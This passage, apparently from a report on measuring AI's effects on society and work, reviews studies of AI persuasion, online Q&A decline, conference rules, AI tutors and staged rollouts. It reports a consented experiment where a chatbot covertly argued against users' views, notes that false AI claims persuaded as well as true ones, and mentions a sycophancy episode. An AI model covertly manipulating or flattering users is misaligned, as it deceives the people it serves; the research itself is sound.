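Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI persuades people better than human experts do. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, then rated it again. Half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters shifted opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI models shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

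The AI models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which models made things up.

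In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

These results show what AI can do in a conversation, but the effect on society depends on how much of the change lasts. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When the people in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

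### Eight weeks of hidden argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Kalla had already co-written *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which found that AI models outperform campaign advertisements in survey experiments. Kalla therefore began the new study accepting that AI is persuasive when people sit down to talk politics with it.

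The team built its own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving everyone four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. The first group kept the ordinary chatbot. In the second, for eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

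The eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues also calculated how many people would have voted differently on a payment of $1,500 a month. The open conversation changed the vote by 21 percentage points, while the hidden arguments changed it by 1 point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so their true effect on votes may be zero.

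Part of the explanation is that few people encountered the arguments. Forty percent of the group never saw basic income mentioned, and being in the group raised a person's chance of receiving at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect by that share gives an estimate for those who were reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so the arguments must also have been weaker. The sentences about basic income totaled 54 words in a typical conversation with a hidden argument and 212 in the open conversation.

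The comparison between 1 and 21 points somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about a seventh of AI's effect remained after several months. If the 0.36 faded in the same way, about 0.05 would remain, close to the 0.034 from hidden arguments, though this is a rough calculation across different countries and subjects. Velez and colleagues also looked at people who'd had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey. Among them, the effect on those the argument reached was larger, at 0.14, but still well below 0.36, so fading explains only part of the gap.

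The researchers, who had designed the chatbot, expected nearly everyone in the group to come across basic income at least once in their conversations with it. They had chosen the topic because it comes up in conversations about work and money, and they had tested their instructions on participants' real conversations from the first four weeks to see how often the chatbot would raise it. After the next five weeks, they were surprised to find that only a third of the group had come across it, so they added an economic news story and suggested topics to every participant's screen.

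Real elections may offer even fewer opportunities. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterms. About 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent, or about 25 of the 250,000 conversations sampled, asked for advice on how to vote.

A company that wanted to influence voters could go further than this experiment did, for example by training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to. But it would run a greater risk of discovery, since even the instructions used in the experiment led users to rate the chatbot as more biased and less worth recommending. A small effect can still matter if enough people use the same chatbot. If a fifth of voters used one that shifted their votes by 1 point, the total would move by 0.2 points, and a few elections are closer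 than that.

Both sides of the dispute over deployment can cite these experiments. A laboratory test showed that AI could persuade people but greatly overstated how much it would do so in daily use, as advocates of learning from use would expect. But the researchers learned this without any company having to try it on the public, by studying 3,160 people who had agreed to take part and knew that they might encounter persuasion.

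### The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

Some effects of ChatGPT became visible only after its release. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared activity on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, with activity on similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. These were Russian and Chinese programming sites, in countries with limited access to ChatGPT, and English-language mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then worse at mathematics.

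Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow was 25 percent lower than it would have been if it had changed at the same rate as activity on the comparison sites. The researchers regard 25 percent as a minimum because some people on the comparison sites were using ChatGPT too.

Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the votes that posts received did not change significantly, which suggests that the website lost good contributions to ChatGPT as well as duplicate and careless questions. A programmer who asks ChatGPT gets a quick answer, but other people can't find that answer through a search engine, as they could when it was posted on the website. AI companies also lose a source of text for training future models.

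The decline continued. Stack Overflow's public records show roughly 25,000 new questions in December 2024, about an eighth of the monthly number at the site's peak. ChatGPT's contribution to this later decline is harder to estimate, because the site had been shrinking before ChatGPT existed and the comparison sites became a less useful baseline as AI improved at mathematics and spread to more countries.

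Within a week of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Stack Overflow's moderators banned answers written with it because they feared a flood of plausible but wrong ones. They had not prepared for the decline in questions that followed. Some programmers predicted right after the release that people would stop asking questions on the site, but they didn't say how large the drop would be or when it would come, so their guess could not have helped anyone plan.

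A modeller could have usefully predicted that if a free program answered most programming questions immediately, people would ask it first. Putting a number on this would have required knowing how good the program would be and how many programmers would trust it. Del Rio-Chanona, a leading advocate of simulation, measured the size of the effect afterwards.

### A conference that rewrote its rules

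Institutions can change their rules when AI changes what people send them. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 paper submissions for both 2025 and 2026. For 2027, its public list showed 1,665.

In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more if it did nothing to limit them. It also listed the growth at other conferences with earlier deadlines. STOC would receive 1,200 papers if it grew like SODA, another theory conference, about 1,330 if it grew like ITCS, a third theory conference, and 2,400 if it grew like the machine-learning conference ICLR. The actual number was only slightly above the committee's range. The forecast covered a short period and was based on conferences that the same change had already affected, and the committee did not need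 a simulation to make it.

The number of papers was only part of the problem. Proving an important theorem used to require understanding it, so a good paper was also evidence that its authors could explain the work. The committee writes that AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the solutions. A conference that selected papers as before might fill its programme with speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

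STOC therefore changed several rules. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Submissions are now public and carry their authors' names, which reviewers previously did not see. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and a paper whose video did not arrive by 16 November counts as withdrawn, so the final number of submissions may be below 1,665.

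The committee calls the new rules experiments and plans to keep those that work, but it will have trouble telling which ones do. The rules apply to every paper and all began in the same year, so a better or worse conference in 2027 could be due to any of them. Popper's piecemeal engineer would have introduced one rule at a time, but with submissions doubling in a year, the committee could hardly delay the others. No one can know how many papers would have been submitted without the limit of five per author.

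A simulation built in 2025 could have projected part of this. A modeller who knew the number of papers could have shown reviewers falling behind, because 1,665 papers divided among 99 committee members is about 17 each, compared with 8 each for 800 papers. But the simulation would still have used the old rules, because the modeller would have had no reason to include a compulsory video.

Other conferences have responded differently. FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in papers for 2026 but allows it for 2027 if authors disclose it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026). FOCS, the other leading conference in STOC's field, is still asking its members what to change, in a survey open until January 2027 (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, *FOCS community survey*, 2026).

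### A sentencing tool that lawyers hardly used

In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders, who represent defendants unable to pay for a lawyer, software that predicts the sentence a client is likely to receive. Knowing the likely sentence helps a lawyer judge whether a plea bargain is a good offer. The lawyers had expressed strong interest in the software beforehand, and it predicted sentences more accurately than they did, but they mostly ignored it.

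They then used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentences. Hypothetically, if the software shortened a sentence by a month whenever a lawyer used it, but lawyers used it in only 5 percent of cases, the average sentence would fall by about a day and a half. Sentences vary by years, so a change that small would be too hard to detect.

A forecast based on the software's accuracy, or on what the lawyers said they wanted, would have overestimated the effect. In 2016 Abrams was looking for a defenders' office to test a predictive tool, which he thought could be particularly useful to less experienced lawyers and help them convince sceptical clients (Simple Justice, *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?*, 2016). In interviews for the 2026 study, lawyers said that habits were hard to change and that they doubted the benefits. Some distrusted the software because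 it lacked information they had about a client, even though its predictions were still better than theirs.

Judges have also ignored or departed from the recommendations of similar tools. Pennsylvania told its courts to consult a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, but *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) found through interviews that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. The reasons were mainly organisational and had little to do with personal distrust of technology. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges who did take risk scores into account still departed systematically from the recommendations, apparently because they had other aims. The scores produced no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the recommendations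 strictly, but that simulation alone would not have shown a planner how the courts would use the program.

These tools are older and simpler than today's AI models, and the lawyers could choose whether to use them. The result might be different if a defenders' office required its staff to use the software or built it into the program where they already write case notes.

### Three trials of AI tutors

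Even when people use a tool, its effect can depend on the institution around it. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported results in 2026. In Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, teachers used the Gemini tutor in their lessons for eight weeks. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* studied 18 Tennessee middle schools that used the learning website Khan Academy with an AI tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, compared sections of the same university courses with and without access to a tutor.

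| Trial | How students met the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers led its use | Maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations, most among stronger students |
| Tennessee | Available on a learning website | Small gains, similar to those from the website without a tutor, and little use |
| US university | Available as part of the course | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

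A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 to about 40th place, while a loss of 0.37 would move the same student to about 64th. In Sierra Leone, the gain exceeded a normal year's progress. An education ministry that applied that trial's estimate to universities would have predicted a gain instead of a loss.

The trials fit the explanation that AI tutors work when teachers lead their use and fail when students use them alone, but they can't establish it because they also differ in the software, the students' ages and what the researchers measured. A test score and a final grade may respond to different things. To isolate the teacher's role, researchers would have to give similar classes the same tutor, with and without a teacher leading its use.

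The Tennessee result resembles the public defenders' experience, since access to a tool had little effect where few people used it. An average of the three results would be nearly useless to a forecaster because it would describe none of the settings and would change with every added trial.

### Why institutions are the hardest to model

The STOC committee's decision may have been harder to forecast than the number of clerks who will lose their jobs. Unusual reactions by some workers and employers may cancel out across a labour market, but there is only one STOC committee, and it adopted its rules by a vote after long debate.

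The committee's response also affects later submissions. Suppose a modeller correctly projects that, under the current limit of five papers per author, AI would double the number of papers again for 2028. If the committee responds by lowering the limit to two, submissions may fall instead. The modeller could represent that response with a rule, such as "lower the limit whenever submissions exceed 1,500". But the committee could just as easily recruit more reviewers, charge a fee, or let AI do the first round of reviews, and each would give authors a different reason to change their behaviour. A generative simulation of the committee might suggest other responses, but it would be as hard to validate as a simulation of social media.

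New rules can also make the old measurements misleading. STOC's 1,665 submissions for 2027 are not quite comparable to its 800 for 2026, because an author now has to sign the paper publicly and record a talk about it. If submissions fell to 1,000 in 2028, that number alone would not show whether researchers were using AI less or the rules had discouraged people who could not explain their papers.

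Planners can still forecast the pressure on an institution better than its response. A tax office could follow the STOC committee's example by asking similar offices how much their correspondence has grown since people began using AI agents to write letters, and preparing for a range of volumes. It could also work out in advance which rules it might change, and try each change at one branch first. A longer study of how well the old rules worked might come out too late to help, since the rules may have changed by then. FAccT's ban on AI-generated text, for example, lasted only one year.

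## What a staged rollout can measure

A tax office that tries a new rule at one branch can compare that branch with the others. OpenAI gave up most of that comparison when it opened Dots to every $20 subscriber at once. If a bank that bought Dots in December employs fewer clerks in June, the agent may be the reason, but so may a merger, a recession or the long decline in clerical work. Banks that didn't buy Dots are a poor comparison because firms adopt AI where they expect the highest returns, as Lee points out. A bank that already planned to cut clerical work has more reason than others to buy an agent.

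To measure the agent's effects, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. A staged rollout allows a good estimate if similar people get access at different times, for reasons unrelated to how they would have fared anyway. The researcher can then compare people who have access with those still waiting. The stages of the Dots release don't meet this condition, because the first users chose to pay $100 a month and probably differ from later users.

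### Support staff who got AI at different times

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a large software company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. The staff, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. The assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, suggested replies that staff could edit or ignore.

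After a small randomised pilot, practical limits determined much of the rollout's timing. Everyone needed a three-hour training session, only two people could run the sessions, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not have to wait. The average share of a team with the assistant rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to about 70 percent in January 2021. People who did the same job in the same office therefore got the assistant in different months.

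The records cover 3 million chats by 5,172 people, of whom 1,636 used the assistant. In these records, the measured effect depends a lot on which comparison is made.

| Comparison | Problems solved per hour | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with the assistant and staff who never got it | 2.5 and 1.7 | 47% |
| Staff after and before they got it | 2.5 and 2.0 | 25% |
| Change among staff who got it, less the change among colleagues in the same months | – | 15% |

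Comparing support staff who had the assistant with those who didn't gives a benefit of 47 percent, which is too high because the people who got the assistant were already faster. Comparing staff before and after they got it gives 25 percent, which is too high partly because support staff improve with practice anyway. A difference-in-differences calculation that also allows for each person's experience gives 15 percent, so a company that compared only users and non-users would have estimated the benefit at about three times that figure.

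Less experienced and less skilled staff gained most, solving about 30 percent more problems per hour. Staff with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as staff with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The best staff got slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that when outages stopped the software's suggestions, staff still worked faster than they had before the rollout, so they had apparently learned from the assistant.

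Managers chose who trained when, so some of the gain could reflect their choices. Alibaba avoided this problem in its own customer service by assigning an AI assistant at random. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that staff with the assistant finished chats sooner and got better ratings from customers, and that weaker performers again gained most. The finding about weaker performers is fairly secure because the two companies used different software and rollout designs.

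A company can also create a comparison group by accident. *AI and jobs* describes how GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, gave its AI tool Copilot free to developers on one side of a cut-off in an internal ranking. Developers just above and below a cut-off are nearly alike, so researchers could compare them. Among 187,489 developers, those with free access did more coding and less project management. GitHub lost nothing by this, but the researchers had to know where the cut-off was to make the comparison.

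None of these studies shows whether AI reduces the number of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on how many people the company wanted to employ. They note that an employer whose novices become more productive might hire more of them or look for an AI system that replaces them altogether.

### When the comparison group is affected too

Comparing a group that has AI with one that doesn't gives a misleading result if the first group's AI also affects the second group. Suppose 100 firms each sell $100 of goods and ten of them get an AI agent. Each of the ten uses it to raise its sales to $109, entirely by taking customers from the other 90, whose sales fall to $99 each. A researcher who compares the groups finds a benefit of $10 per firm. But the ten firms gained $90 in total and the others lost $90, so total sales did not change.

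A larger trial of the same kind would repeat the error. The table continues the example with more firms using the agent.

| Firms with the agent | Sales of each firm with it | Sales of each firm without it | Measured benefit | Average sales of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $100 | – | $100 |
| 10% | $109 | $99 | 10 points | $100 |
| 50% | $105 | $95 | 10 points | $100 |
| 90% | $101 | $91 | 10 points | $100 |

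The measured benefit stays at 10 points until every firm has the agent and there are no firms left to take customers from. The last column shows the true effect, but a researcher can see it only by comparing whole markets with different shares of firms that have AI.

Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a trial of this kind in France, though it tested help for unemployed graduates, not AI (*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, 2013). They randomly varied the share of eligible job seekers offered help in 235 local areas, from none to all. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. But part of the gain came at the expense of other job seekers in the same area, and the gain had disappeared within a year. A trial that compared only individuals would have made the scheme look much better than it was.

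Comparing areas still leaves out effects that cross their borders. If the firms in one French town get AI agents, they may take customers from firms in the next town, which the researcher is using as a comparison. A small stage also can't reveal the economy-wide effect, because some effects are too small to notice until the whole country is involved. Suppose a trial puts 1,000 clerks out of work in a region with 20,000 vacancies they could fill. Most will find work, and wages will hardly move. If the same happens in every region at once, clerks who might have moved to another region will find its vacancies taken by local clerks. National taxes, interest rates and the prices of goods sold nationwide also stay almost the same during a local trial, but may change after a national release.

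*AI Behavioral Science* says that designers of AI systems tend to pursue goals within one setting and ignore spillovers to and from other settings. A trial inside one company also misses spillovers if it measures only what the AI's users produce.

### Programmers who wrote more code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports such a spillover inside a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the code. By April 2026 the average developer was making 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 early in 2025, which met the target.

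He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 to find out how much of this increase was due to AI. They compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how colleagues' output changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase was shared by users and non-users. Some of it may also be due to AI, for example to automatic reviewers that sped up everyone's work, so the full effect could be from 1.5 to 2.1 times. Two stricter methods, which compared users only with developers who had not yet started using AI, gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent, and neither is clearly different from zero.

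The comparison between developers who used AI and those who didn't got weaker as more of them adopted it. After a new model came out in February 2026, only 36 developers in the study were still working without AI, and people who avoid a tool that nearly all their colleagues use are unlikely to be typical.

Much of the burden fell on reviewers. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. Reviewers faced this extra work whether or not they used AI, so a comparison of users with non-users would miss it. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring about obvious faults but less so about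 faults that take years to show.

Pull requests measure activity rather than the finished program a customer cares about. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares the two for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. With all the current AI tools, developers made 180 percent more commits (saved batches of code changes), but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases (packaged versions that people can install).

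Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the steps that people still have to do. They describe each step as combining the output of the step before with human effort, and estimate that the two are hard to substitute for each other. If human effort stays the same and the previous step's output is multiplied by *A*, a standard formula with their estimates multiplies this step's output by:

(0.75 × *A*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

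The early version of Copilot, which only completed code as a developer typed, raised lines of code by 228 percent, so *A* is 3.28 for the next step. Applying the formula repeatedly gives results close to the measured values.

| Step | Measured increase | Increase from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting value) |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
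| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

Demirer and colleagues chose the two constants to fit these figures, so the match is not independent evidence. But the formula shows how strong the bottleneck would be, since releases would have risen by only about 9 percent even if Copilot had made writing code instantaneous. Newer agents do better because they also take over some of the later steps, which moves the bottleneck.

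App stores show what happened after release. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet.

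A government would conclude that programmers had almost tripled their output if it judged a rollout by commits, but would see no gain if it judged by app use. Similarly, an AI agent may help a tax office send twice as many letters while taxpayers wait just as long for a correct bill, because one official still has to approve each correction.

### Which findings survive a better model

A trial that follows people for a year measures the effect of AI that is a year old when it ends. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over a one-year study, the time horizon therefore grows by a factor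 of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

and over two years by a factor of about 100. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent under different assumptions, although the horizons themselves were much less certain. A change of 10 percent would put the growth over a year between 8 and 13 times.

Work in real offices may change more slowly than that. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations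 implied. A workplace study may therefore stay useful for longer than the tenfold growth suggests.

Publication adds to the delay. Customer-support staff got their assistant in late 2020, and the first draft of the study appeared in April 2023. By the time Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the final version in a journal in 2025, companies could buy far better models.

The size of an effect usually goes out of date first. Demirer and colleagues found that code completion raised commits by 36 percent and that later agents, which write code alongside the developer, raised them by 109 percent. The order of the effects lasted better than their size, since for both kinds of tool the increase was largest in lines of code and much smaller in releases. The finding that weaker support staff gain most has also lasted, from a tool introduced in 2020 to Alibaba's trial. But it holds only while a person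 answers the customer, because an employer whose AI system handles chats alone may no longer need the novices that earlier tools helped.

Findings about people may stay accurate longest. How long a dismissed clerk takes to find other work depends on savings, training, family and local vacancies, as well as on AI. A careful estimate from 2026 could still be a reasonable guide in 2028, unless AI has also closed off the jobs that clerks used to move into.

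The two studies of programmers reach different conclusions about whether practice or better models do more to increase the gains from AI. The study by He and colleagues found that developers gained more as they accumulated experience with AI, and found no extra gain for users after new models came out. Demirer and colleagues looked at people who took up the programming agent Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gains rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, so the researchers credit better models more than practice. The answer matters to a ministry because offices that start late will need many months to catch up if practice matters most, but could cut jobs almost at once if the model does.

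Neither study can separate the effect of practice from that of better models, because developers gained experience while the models improved. A company could separate them by randomly assigning some new users to the older model for three months and giving the rest the latest one. If both groups improved equally, practice would be the main cause. Similarly, He and colleagues recommend staggered rollouts to distinguish the two effects.

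The measuring tools also go out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, which is too short to test models that can work for longer. A trial that measured only whether office agents can book meetings would have the same problem if the next model could also negotiate with suppliers.

### Who holds the data

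AI companies hold the most detailed records of how people use AI, and outsiders see mainly what the companies choose to publish, such as Anthropic's Economic Index. In 2025, OpenAI's economists and academic colleagues published a similar study of ChatGPT, using software to sort more than a million conversations by topic. The study found that over 70 percent of messages by then were unrelated to work.

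These publications are useful, and few other industries release anything comparable. But the conversations are private, so outsiders can't check how the software sorted them. Outsiders also can't tell whether the same person used a rival's chatbot. As with the copywriters who used GPT-3, even the companies' own economists can't tell from these records what happens to jobs.

Demirer and colleagues identified users of AI agents mainly from public activity on GitHub, then used Microsoft's internal data, which also covers private projects, to check how many they had missed. For agents that work unattended, the public method found only 24 percent of users. Without access to Microsoft's data, nobody outside the company could have known how incomplete the public data was.

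A company that grants access usually keeps some control over what others can see. The employer in the study by He and colleagues took no part in the analysis, but it does not let them share the data, so other researchers can check their code but not their results. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say that evidence was missing, but readers have to trust METR that the evidence supports those conclusions.

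A national statistics office could solve much of this. OpenAI could give the office a list of the firms that bought agents and when they bought them. The office would match the list to payroll and tax records and publish the results for groups of firms. OpenAI would not see anyone's pay, and officials would not read any conversations. Denmark already links survey answers about chatbots to official records of pay and hours, so the method is practical where such records exist. The office would also count firms that never bought an agent, which OpenAI cannot do.

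### A rollout designed for learning

Governments have used staged rollouts to learn what a policy does. In the late 1990s Mexico introduced Progresa, which paid poor families if their children attended school. The program could not start everywhere at once, so the government chose 506 villages for the evaluation and randomly picked 320 to begin first. The other 186 joined about a year and a half later. The villages that waited showed what would have happened without the payments, and nobody had to be refused permanently.

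A rollout of AI agents for offices could work in much the same way. The organisers would first write down the outcomes they plan to measure, for example the hiring of clerks under 25, clerks' total pay, and how long people who lose clerical jobs stay out of work. Lee argues that a prediction about AI and labour has to specify the outcome, the level (such as a firm or a region) and the time horizon. A trial needs the same precision, because otherwise the organisers could search through dozens of results afterwards and report the most flattering one.

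They would then randomly divide regions into three groups, in which none, a quarter or three quarters of firms could buy the agent. Comparing firms within a region would show the benefit to users, and comparing regions would include spillovers between local firms. The number of regions depends on how small an effect the organisers want to detect. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is:

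16 × (normal spread between regions / size of the effect)²

Suppose growth in office employment typically differs by 2 percentage points between regions, for reasons unrelated to AI. Detecting an effect of 4 points would take four regions in each group. Detecting an effect of 1 point would take 64 in each group, or 192 across three groups, which is about half the metropolitan areas in the United States. Smaller countries have fewer regions, so a rollout there could detect only large effects.

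The organisers would also need a rule for stopping, which OpenAI's release of GPT-2 lacked. They might postpone the next stage if hiring of young clerks falls 10 percent further in regions with the agent than in regions without it. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, eight quarterly checks have a 34 percent chance of producing at least one. Medical researchers deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at early checks. A rule based only on users' satisfaction would be easier to apply, but the sycophancy episode showed that it can be badly misleading.

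Competition is the main obstacle to a clean trial. If OpenAI withheld Dots from firms in half the country, Meta could sell them its own assistant, and the trial would compare two AI agents instead of an agent with none. Employees might also use AI through private accounts. Demirer and colleagues expected so much hidden use of AI among programmers that they took their comparison group from a year earlier. A clean trial would therefore need an agreement between companies or a law. Firms told to wait would object that rivals elsewhere had an advantage. Clerks in the first regions could object too, though the organisers could partly address their complaint by guaranteeing their pay during the trial.

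Public offices avoid many of these problems. A tax authority decides when each branch gets an AI agent, its branches don't compete for customers, and legislators can ask it for the results. It could choose the order by lottery at almost no extra cost. Such a trial would show how AI affects tax officials and taxpayers, but not how a bank under pressure from competitors would treat its clerks.

### How simulation could help

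A modeller could improve such a trial before it begins. In the occupational mobility model, for example, childcare workers and electricians are also harmed, so organisers who measured only clerks' jobs could miss that harm. Unemployment among electricians falls at first in the preprint's simulations, so a short trial could show a benefit just before the harm appeared. The modeller can also run the trial a thousand times on simulated regions, with a known effect built in, and count how often each design detects it.

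The trial would then supply facts that modellers now have to guess, such as whether firms dismiss clerks or wait for them to leave, and how many clerks firms still want once they have an agent. The results would also show where the rules are wrong. *AI Behavioral Science* treats simulation, prediction and experiments as separate uses of AI in research, each needing its own kind of validation. Even if a model helped to design a good experiment, its forecasts would still need to be tested separately.

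In a 2006 paper, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin modeled how Mexican parents decide whether to send their children to school or to work. They fitted the model without data from the families that received payments in the Progresa trial, then used it to predict the payments' effect. The prediction was reasonably close to the trial's result, which gave them some grounds for using the model to study payment schemes that Mexico had never tried. Their task was easier because they modeled separate families rather than an economy of interacting actors.

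For AI agents, the modeller could fit a simulation to the regions where a quarter of firms had access, then publish a forecast for the regions where three quarters did before seeing their results. Suppose clerical hiring falls by 4 percent in the first group and the simulation predicts a fall of 12 percent in the second. If the true figure is 11 percent, the model has passed an out-of-sample test of what happens as more firms adopt, which small trials can't show. If the true figure is 25 percent, firms may be copying one another faster than the model's rules allow, and the modeller should correct those rules before anyone uses the model to project the effects of a national release. A model that passed would still have to be extended to national wages, prices and taxes, which no regional trial can test.
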